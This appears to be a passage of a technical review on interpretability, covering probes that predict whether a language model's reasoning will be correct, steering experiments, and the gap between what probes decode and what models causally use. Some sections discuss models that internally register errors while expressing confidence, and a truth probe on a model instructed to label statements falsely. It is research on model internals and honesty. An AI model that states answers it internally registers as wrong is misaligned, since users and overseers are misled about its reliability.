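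For a version of Llama 8B trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, the AUROC was 0.82 on GSM8K (school word problems), 0.84 on MATH (competition problems), 0.80 on the harder AIME competition and 0.67 on the logic questions of KnowLogic. A probe trained on KnowLogic scored 0.74 to 0.81 on the three mathematical datasets, so it ranked answers better there than on KnowLogic itself, although its probabilities were less accurate. Stopping the model as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 24% of the tokens without reducing accuracy. The researchers conclude that the models encode whether their answers are correct but fail to exploit this information.

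Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (*Knowing Before Saying*, 2025) used a probe to predict whether answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B would be correct, before the models had written anything. On mathematics problems chosen so that guessing would be right half the time, the probe was right 60.0% to 76.4% of the time. It had three hidden layers, so this result doesn't show that the information is linearly decodable. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) used linear probes on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probes trained on trivia questions also predicted success on other factual questions.

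In *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models*, David (2025) probed Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B after the first few tokens of reasoning, using 750 easy and 750 hard problems from MATH. After four tokens, a linear probe predicted whether the solution would be correct with an AUROC of 0.84.

### Easy problems and visible wording

Much of David's result could come from the difficulty of the problems. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy ones and 32.1% of the hard ones. Easy problems therefore account for 72.6% of its correct solutions but only 18.0% of its wrong ones. A predictor that knew only which group a problem came from would have an AUROC of

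0.5 + (0.726 − 0.180) / 2 ≈ 0.77.

The probe did better than that, and still scored 0.77 among the easy problems alone and 0.72 among the hard ones. But problems within each group also differ in difficulty, so the probe may still have relied partly on difficulty. Solution length is another possible clue, because 566 of the 1,500 solutions reached the 512-token limit. If David counted solutions without an answer as wrong, the probe may partly have predicted which ones would reach the limit before giving an answer.

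Linear probes on hidden states predict a problem's difficulty well. Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, trained probes on 60 models, and on one set of competition problems the predictions had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with human difficulty labels. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) predicted both human difficulty and the model's own success rate from hidden states taken before the model starts writing. The correlation was 0.83 to 0.87 for human difficulty but only 0.40 to 0.64 for success rate.

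The wording of a problem also helps predict whether the solution will be correct. Afzal and colleagues trained BERT on the question text alone, and it came within 1.6 to 7.3 percentage points of their probe in all six combinations of model and dataset.

The mix of problems may also explain a disagreement about when correctness becomes decodable. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026) probed Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K and found an average AUROC of only about 0.63 from early steps and up to 0.87 from late ones. David deliberately combined easy and hard problems, so an early probe could use differences in difficulty to predict correctness. Sun and colleagues' late probe also reads the hidden state just before the final-answer marker, when the answer may already appear in the solution.

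### A looped model as a test case

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, tested these explanations on Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its 48 layers four times per token. Each problem was a short list of facts and rules followed by a statement that the model had to judge true, false or unknown.

Kirin first cut each solution just before the line for the final answer. This was too late, since in one set 56% of the usable solutions had already stated the correct conclusion. The later tests therefore used only the first 48 tokens of solutions that had not stated an answer by that point. The table gives results for 412 such solutions, of which 45 were wrong.

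| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probability of the tokens written so far | 0.515 |
| Word counts in the problem and the 48 tokens | 0.641 |
| Length of the problem and number of proof steps | 0.686 |
| Hidden states | 0.758 |
| The same text, read by a fine-tuned DeBERTa | 0.770 |

DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, did as well as the probe without access to the hidden states, so the probe's advantage over the first two rows may not come from information hidden from a reader of the text. But DeBERTa's result was fragile. Its AUROC fell to 0.523 when Kirin labelled each solution by its first final answer instead of its last.

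On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, Kirin added six facts about each question to the token probabilities. This baseline scored 0.681, the hidden states scored 0.683, and the two combined scored 0.734. The 95% interval for the combination's gain over the baseline was −0.006 to 0.109, which includes zero.

Comparing a correct and a wrong solution to the same question controls for difficulty. The probe scored the correct one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, where guessing gives 50%, so it detected more than difficulty. Word counts did equally well, at 75%. Both seem to have detected haste. In a larger set of pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong solution gave its answer first, but only 52% otherwise. On GSM8K and on another version of the model, the same test gave 53% and 57%, too close to 50% to establish an effect.

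*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) makes the stronger claim that models internally detect errors while expressing confidence in their answers. Its linear probe had an AUROC of 0.95 on finished solutions by Qwen2.5-3B. After only the first step, the probe's AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.59 for word counts.

The selection experiment suggests that the probe mostly detected how difficult a problem was. When the probe chose among 12 solutions to the same problem, its choice was correct 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for the most common answer. At least one of the 12 was correct for 88% of the problems. If the probe could distinguish correct from incorrect solutions to the same problem as well as its AUROC implies, it should have come much closer to 88%.

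### Finding the step that fails

Even perfectly predicting whether the final answer is correct would not show where a solution went wrong. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) looked for the failing step in wrong solutions by Qwen3 4B and 8B to hard mathematics problems. They cut each solution at many points and had the model continue up to 16 times from each. They defined the failing step as the one after which the share of successful continuations stays at or below 10%. For example, if the model continues eight times from each of five successive points, and 4, 2, 3, 0 and 0 of those continuations succeed, the failing step lies between the third and fourth points.

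Some wrong solutions have no such step, either because the model could not solve the problem from the start or because it could still have recovered at the end. Final-answer labels don't distinguish these cases. Every step of a wrong solution receives the label "wrong", including the sound steps before the error. The researchers prove that the best possible probe trained on such labels estimates

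P(final answer correct | hidden states so far).

This estimate might drop at the failing step, but the labels don't mark that step. The paper also proves that if a solution could still recover or fail depending on what the model writes next, no probe that reads only the text so far can determine which will happen.

The probe for the final answer had an AUROC of 0.81 in both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier using 11 features of the text, such as the number of sentences. In the 8B model, the probe rated 81% of the solutions that had failed at one step as at least 50% likely to be correct, compared with 47% of the wrong solutions that were still recoverable. It was therefore less reliable for solutions that had failed at one step, where a warning would have been more useful than another attempt.

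The researchers then trained probes to locate the failing step. These steps tend to come late, typically about 70% of the way through a solution in the 4B model, so the baseline guessed a fixed fraction of the solution's length. None of ten training runs beat this baseline, but an average of five probes did in one of two versions, which suggests that the hidden states contain some information about the failing step. The labels may be too noisy to show more, since each depends on a handful of continuations. Another problem is that, for about half of the solutions, the hidden state stored for the last step came from an earlier step.

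### ChainSearch

Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, object that Zhang and colleagues' models may have memorised MATH problems, which were public before the models were trained. They also point out that stopping a model early does not test whether correctness has a direction that can steer the model. They therefore trained a transformer with only 3 million parameters on ChainSearch, a task they based on the numbers game from the television show *Countdown*.

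The player combines some or all of six numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75 and a target of 425, one solution is 10 × 50 = 500 and then 500 − 75 = 425. The model writes out each calculation followed by the numbers that remain, and writes "BACK" when it returns to an earlier position. The researchers can thus label every position by whether the target is still reachable, and every solution by whether its final expression is correct.

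Linear probes predicted the final result better than chance from early in a solution. Their AUROC rose to about 0.94 by the end, when the text itself may show whether the search has succeeded.

The labels for reachable positions should be exact, but the paper's example of a dead end is wrong. It treats 425 as unreachable after 6 × 75 = 450, yet 50 ÷ 10 × 3 + 10 = 25, and 450 − 25 = 425. If the program that produced the labels made similar errors, the reachability results are less reliable. The labels for final answers would not be affected.

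The researchers steered the model with three kinds of direction: a probe's weights, the difference between the average activations of correct and incorrect solutions, and a vector optimised to make correct answers more likely. They generated solutions to 256 new problems with and without steering. These are some of the results for steering attention heads.

| Direction | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
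|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 5 | 4 |
| Optimised vector | 5 | 3 |
| Probe weights, all 22 heads | 3 | 7 |

Steering at other layers, positions and strengths gave no consistent improvement either. Steering did change the length of solutions and how often the model backtracked, so the edits were strong enough to affect the output. But so few answers changed that the test could have missed a small benefit. The result for the optimised vector is the most informative, because that vector does not depend on a probe. It suggests that steering with one fixed vector is part of the problem, not only the direction taken from the probe.

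### Steering larger models

Results for larger models are mixed. Kirin chose directions in seven ways and found no consistent gain. Yuan and colleagues gained at most 4 points by removing the probe's error direction, and the 3B model lost 6 points at the highest strength. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) decoded correctness in six diffusion models for code, which refine a whole text over several rounds, but found no dependable gain from steering. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) used a probe to decide when a model should ask a question about its own solution, but the interruptions were as likely to ruin a correct solution as to fix a wrong one.

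By contrast, *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) reports that steering raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K from 79.3% to 84.6%. It corrected 38.7% of the wrong solutions and made 3.3% of the correct ones wrong. The method uses a different direction for each phase of a solution, and steering was often more effective in early phases than in later ones. Sun and colleagues report modest gains from a method that steers only when a solution strays from the typical path of correct ones. Lugoloobi and Russell also improved accuracy by steering towards "easier", so a direction for difficulty may be useful even though it complicates the interpretation of probes. The ChainSearch result mainly concerns fixed vectors, so it is compatible with the success of methods that adapt to the course of a solution.

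*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* goes further and builds a separate direction for every question. The researchers averaged the hidden states from the question's chain of thought that gave the correct answer when patched in (c₊) and those that did not (c₋), and computed

d = c₊ − 0.5 c₋.

They then asked the model to answer without a chain of thought and, before it wrote anything, rotated its last hidden state to point along d. Average accuracy on 25 tasks rose from 46% to 85% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 52% to 86% in Qwen 2.5 7B. With a chain of thought, the models reached 69% and 77%.

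These gains require knowing the correct answer in advance, because it determines which states go into c₊. On a yes-or-no question, a direction could raise accuracy just by favouring the right word. This could explain Qwen's result on one task, where a probe barely separated successful states from unsuccessful ones (AUROC 0.52) but the directions raised accuracy to 86%. On GSM8K, the models wrote short calculations before answering, so the directions seem to do more there than favour a word. But a single direction averaged over all the questions in a task gave no improvement, and neither did directions predicted from the question alone. The experiment shows that a suitable edit exists for most questions, but it gives no way to find that edit when the answer is unknown.

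### Whether later steps affect the answer

If a model settles on its answer early, a probe on the first tokens may be predicting the quality of that answer and not of the reasoning still to come. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested how much written steps matter in three models with 6.7 to 9 billion parameters. They introduced an error into one step, deleted everything after it, and measured the change in the model's margin, the logit of the correct answer minus that of its strongest rival:

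loss of confidence = 100 × (original margin − new margin) / |original margin|.

They report that the loss peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a solution and that later steps contribute little. However, in their detailed results for the logic problems of PrOntoQA, the peak came at the last of 16 steps in two of the three models. They acknowledge that deleting the later steps makes the measure ambiguous, since a small loss may only mean that the steps before the error were already sufficient.

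Gemma 2 9B showed the clearest sign of an answer that doesn't depend on the written steps. It was 99% accurate on PrOntoQA, but errors in its reasoning raised its margin by an average of 52.5%. On a bracket-matching task, a linear probe on the same model decoded the number of open brackets with 82% accuracy, while the model answered none of the problems correctly. However, that number appears in the written steps, so the probe may only have recovered it from the text just before.

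Afzal and colleagues stopped models partway through their chains of thought and asked them to answer immediately. The models did slightly better than with no chain of thought but worse than with the full chain, so the later steps still helped on these mathematics problems.

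## Experiments that separate what can be decoded from what is used, from 2025

Steering along correctness directions did not reliably improve ChainSearch solutions, but this is hard to interpret because nobody knows which quantities the model relies on. Other studies both probe a model and intervene on it, often in tasks where the researchers know what a correct answer requires. Elazar and colleagues compared probing with intervention on BERT in 2020, but their only intervention was erasure. The newer studies also patch hidden states and block attention. They find some properties that probes can decode but the model apparently does not use, and some hidden states that affect the answer even though probes can decode little from them.

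### Nested brackets

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small transformers to continue strings of nested brackets. A closing bracket must match the most recent bracket that is still open, known as the top of the stack. The string ([{}]) gives these values:

| Text so far | Depth (brackets still open) | Top of the stack |
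|---|---|---|
| ( | 1 | ( |
| ([ | 2 | [ |
| ([{ | 3 | { |
| ([{} | 2 | [ |
| ([{}] | 1 | ( |
| ([{}]) | 0 | none |

Distance is the number of steps between two brackets in the tree that the nesting forms. The paper gives a distance of 2 for the outermost pair, although those brackets are five positions apart. After `([{`, the depth of 3 means that a bracket can close, but only the top of the stack determines that the closing bracket must be `}`.

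The main models had two layers with one attention head each and handled 20 types of bracket. They chose the right closing bracket at least 98% of the time, even when the matching opening bracket was ten or more positions back. In the version with 64-dimensional hidden states, a linear probe identified the top of the stack with 100% accuracy. The correlation between predicted and true values was 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. The R² for distance was −0.17, which is worse than always guessing the average. Sharma and colleagues count all three as decodable, but the evidence for distance is weak.

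Erasing the depth direction had almost no effect on accuracy. Erasing two distance directions also had almost no effect, although erasing two random directions lowered accuracy by 20 percentage points. In harder versions of the task, blocking the second layer's attention to the top of the stack lowered accuracy by 97 points, while blocking its attention to a random position lowered it by 1. The researchers conclude that the models use only the top of the stack.

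That conclusion rests on comparing two different interventions. When the researchers erased the top-of-stack direction from the hidden state, as they had done for depth and distance, it also did much less damage than blocking attention. When they removed the probes' directions from the vectors that the second layer's head multiplies to compute its attention scores, attention to the top of the stack fell by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. They report no random control for this test, but it suggests that the decoded directions help the head find the right bracket. The experiments show that the models need this attention step, but not that they ignore depth and distance.

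### Counting objects

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found mismatches in both directions between what can be decoded from a 12-layer vision transformer and what it uses. They fine-tuned the model to count black squares and rectangles, from one to ten, until it made no errors. The model's answer comes from a summary token.

In one experiment, one image showed a square and a rectangle, and a second showed only the square, in the same place. The researchers patched the square's hidden state from the first image into the second. A hidden state that described only the square would have changed nothing, because the second image already had a square there. But patching in the middle layers changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, and the reverse patch changed it from 2 to 1.

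Linear probes could not read the count accurately from object tokens in these middle layers. In the final layers, the probes were over 90% accurate, but patching the object tokens no longer changed the answer. Probes on the summary token also reached about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patching that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

Attention could produce this pattern by first copying some information about the second object from the rectangle's token to the square's token. The summary token then receives information from the square's token, so replacing what was copied there changes the count. Patching the summary token at this stage has little effect because later layers keep adding information from the unchanged object tokens. By the final layers, attention has spread the count to every token, including the background, but the summary token no longer receives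 it from them. After the last attention step, the other tokens certainly have no effect, because the answer depends on the summary token alone.

Huang and Chang call this explanation preliminary. Blocking attention from the summary token to the objects at chosen layers would test it.

The middle-layer mismatch may be smaller than it looks, because the probe had to identify the exact count, while a patch only had to shift the answer. Patching the rectangle's token from an image of three objects into an image without the two squares raised the answer from 1 to 2, but never to 3, so the token seems to carry only approximate information about the count. The probe also had only 750 training images for hidden states with 768 entries, so it could have fitted almost any labels. A probe trained on more data might have decoded more from the middle layers.

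### Categories that are easier to read than to change

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied how language models represent categories within categories, such as Tokyo in Japan and Japan in Eastern Asia. They fitted a linear map from an item's hidden state to its category's hidden state at a later layer, then inverted the map to get a direction for each category. To decode an item's category, they chose the direction with the largest dot product with the item's hidden state. To test whether these directions affect the model's answer, they subtracted the current category's direction from the item's hidden state at every layer and added another category's. For "Paris is part of", they might subtract the direction for France and add the one for Germany. They counted an edit as successful if the new category became more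 probable than the old one.

The table averages their results over locations, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and also gives the results for organisms alone.

| Model | Decoding, all (%) | Successful edits, all (%) | Decoding, organisms (%) | Successful edits, organisms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 85 | 57 | 90 | 65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 49 | 75 | 53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82 | 41 | 81 | 35 |
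| Qwen3 14B | 78 | 30 | 80 | 12 |

On a larger test set for Llama 3.1 8B, 56% of edits succeeded, compared with 0.14% of control edits that used random directions of the same length. In a second control, shuffling the category labels reduced decoding accuracy to below 2% in every model. However, the definition of success was lenient, because the new category ranked first in only 31% of cases.

The low success rate in Qwen3 14B shows that these particular directions give poor control over the answer. The model must still use some information about categories, because the researchers kept only items whose category it had identified correctly.

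In Llama 3.1 8B, directions fitted on one domain could often decode categories in another, but edits along them succeeded much less often.

The researchers also tested whether an edit has the right consequences. In one example, they changed only the country of Tiberias, from Israel to Morocco. In separate questions, the model then preferred Northern Africa to Western Asia, and Africa to Asia. When an edit to a location should have changed the country, region and continent, these changed in 30%, 56% and 63% of cases respectively. If the model derived the continent from the edited country, the continent should not change more often than the country. The edit more likely moves the item towards a whole group of related places.

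### A truth probe divided into features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a probe's direction affect a model's answers. They told Gemma 2 9B to label factual statements "True" or "False" incorrectly. The probe's direction at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. Erasing it changed 18.1% of the answers, so the direction as a whole does affect behaviour.

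To divide it, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, or features, from a large fixed set. Here the set had 16,384 features. If dᵢ is a feature's direction and fᵢ is how active it is, then

h ≈ Σ fᵢdᵢ and w·h ≈ Σ fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

The researchers ranked the features in two ways: by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures alignment with the probe, and by how sensitive the model's answer is to small changes in fᵢ. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though this is more than the 0.6 expected by chance. They then removed 16 features at a time.

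| Features removed | Answers changed (%) | Change in the probe's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's score | 17.6 | 39.9 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1 | 4.9 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 16.4 |
| Answer most sensitive to them | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The paper's title overstates these results. The features in the first row, chosen for activity as well as alignment, changed nearly as many answers as erasing the whole direction. A well-aligned feature that is rarely active contributes little to the probe's score or to the answer. The experiment is a good reason not to judge features by a probe's weights alone, but the probe and the model may still rely on much the same information.

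In a test on 800 statements, removing the features changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False". Removing a feature sets its activity to zero, which can shift every answer in the same direction. The changes show that the features influence the answer, but not that the model uses them to tell true statements from false ones.

*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) proposes a test of whether the probe and the next-token prediction use separate pathways. If they do, removing features that feed only the probe should lower its score without changing the next token, and removing features that feed only the next token should change that token without lowering the probe's score.

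### How erasure can mislead

Erasing information in one part of a model can miss copies elsewhere. Sharma and colleagues also trained their small architecture to make verbs agree with their subjects. In three of four training runs, blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance. In the fourth, accuracy collapsed only when they blocked this attention in both layers, because the first layer also carried some of the information. A researcher who had blocked only the second layer in only that run might have concluded that the model didn't need the information.

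*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes a way to check whether a hidden state still contains information about a property after an edit meant to erase it. If the erasure is complete, a probe should assign the same probability to every value of the property. The probes are trained only on unedited hidden states, because the model is frozen and cannot learn to recover the property from edited ones.

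Erasure can also damage other information. Suppose one probe reads size along (1, 0) and another reads colour along (1, 1). Erasing size from the hidden state (2, 1) leaves (0, 1), which changes the colour score from 3 to 1. If the model's answer then changes, the damage to colour information may be the reason. Removing a random direction is a poor control, because in a large hidden state a random direction is nearly orthogonal to the colour direction and leaves colour almost intact. Researchers should also check that probes for other properties still work after erasure.

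### Dormant pathways

Patching along a chosen direction can produce the predicted answer by a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x.

Only h₃ carries the input to the output. The first unit also contains x, but it is disconnected because its outgoing weight is zero. The second could change the output, but it is dormant, since its value is always zero. Suppose a researcher takes a run with x = 1 and patches in the component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run with x = 5:

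1. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and their components along v are 1/√2 and 5/√2.
2. Adding the difference, 4/√2, times v adds (2, 2, 0) to the first hidden state and gives (3, 2, 1).
3. The output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The network behaves as if its input had been 5, but the patch did not change h₃. The patch activated the dormant unit using the difference between the inputs, which it took from the disconnected unit.

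Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. Their test sentences first mention two people, such as Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right answer is Mary. They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that patching along it produces a desired output. The patch came from a sentence with the names in the opposite order and was meant to make the model answer "John". The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured in logits. A 100% reduction means the average preference is zero.

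| What they patched | Preference removed (%) | Answers changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward block | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the feed-forward block | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The direction in the feed-forward block seems to matter, but patching the whole block has no such effect. Most of the direction's effect also depends on components that the block's output matrix maps to zero. This matrix maps 3,072 values to 768, so at least three-quarters of its input dimensions have no effect on its output. The direction in the residual stream passes the same check.

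Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about how networks distribute information. In their view, an intervention that changes 4.2% of answers has failed to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues respond in their paper that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component matters if intervening on it removes half the preference, even if few answers change.

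Wu and colleagues also argue that the check rejects good directions, but their example does not show this. In the three-unit network, they remove the disconnected part of h₃'s direction and calculate an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The patching formula requires a unit vector, but they do not rescale the remaining vector to unit length. With the correct length, the output is 5. The misleading direction also gives 5 after the same treatment, so the check cannot distinguish the two directions in this network and is not a general test for dormant pathways.

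*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that common interventions often produce hidden states unlike those in ordinary runs. This can be harmless, but it can also activate hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured this risk by adding hidden pathways to four language models. The pathways were inactive on every ordinary test sentence. On a pronoun task, when distributed alignment search could use pathways that drove individual units outside their normal range, 81% to 100% of its successes depended mainly on those pathways. The distance between patched and ordinary hidden states did not reliably identify these cases.

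In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on unusual activity in individual units. In Qwen2.5-7B, when Liu and Chen excluded the directions known to matter from their search, about 30% of the successful interventions it found on subject-verb agreement relied on such activity. These figures may be too low because their detector often misses pathways in which every unit stays within its normal range. Successful patches in real models may rarely depend on unusual pathways, but directions trained to change the output need more scrutiny.

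### Maps that can fit any algorithm

Researchers also use patching to test whether a model carries out a particular algorithm. In causal abstraction, they match each intermediate value in the algorithm with part of a hidden state. They then patch that part from another run and check whether the model's answer changes as the algorithm's output would. They separate the hidden state into these parts with a map, which is usually linear, although the definition allows any reversible map.

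Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves it if the map between hidden states and the algorithm's intermediate values is unrestricted. The theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that no two inputs produce the same hidden state at any layer, that every answer is reachable from every layer, and that the network has enough units to match the order of the algorithm's steps. Since each hidden state identifies its input, a complex enough map can itself compute the intermediate value that the researcher attributes to the network. After the patch, the map can then supply a hidden state that leads the network to the predicted answer.

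Their experiments go further than the theorem, because the maps also fitted networks that could not do the task. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, non-linear maps made randomly initialised Pythia models match an algorithm perfectly. In the 410-million-parameter model, linear maps came close to a perfect match only after the model was trained. But the non-linear maps failed when the test sentences used names that were not in the maps' training data. Testing on new names is therefore a useful control, as it is for a probe that might have memorised words.

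Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this problem but could miss values that a model encodes non-linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that uses a value encoded non-linearly, so the restriction may exclude little of what these models use. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even an exact match under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each value.

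### What each kind of evidence supports

The table runs from the weakest evidence that a model uses a property to the strongest.

| Evidence | What it supports | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| High probe accuracy on new examples | The hidden state contains information that predicts the property | Whether the probe did much of the work |
| Accuracy well above control tasks and an untrained network | Training made the property easier to read | Whether later layers use it |
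| Erasure harms performance | The model needs something in the erased directions | Whether general damage explains the effect |
| Erasure does more harm than matched random removal, and other properties stay readable | The model probably depends on the property at that point | How the property affects the answer |
| Patching or steering produces a specific predicted answer more often than matched controls | The edited direction can control the answer | Whether the effect follows the model's normal route |
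| The same result at normal strength, on new examples, with the expected consequences for related answers | The model uses the property in this task | Which algorithm it follows, and whether it uses the property elsewhere |

The edits to OthelloGPT nearly match the last row, because changing one disc made the model produce the full set of legal moves for a board the researchers chose.

If an intervention has no effect, the model may still use copies of the property or encode it along other directions. The same is true when a model fails to apply a word map learned from its prompt. A negative result is more convincing if the same intervention, at the same layer, clearly changes the answer when applied to a property the model must use. Sharma and colleagues' result for depth lacks this support, because erasing the top of the stack from the hidden state also had little effect.
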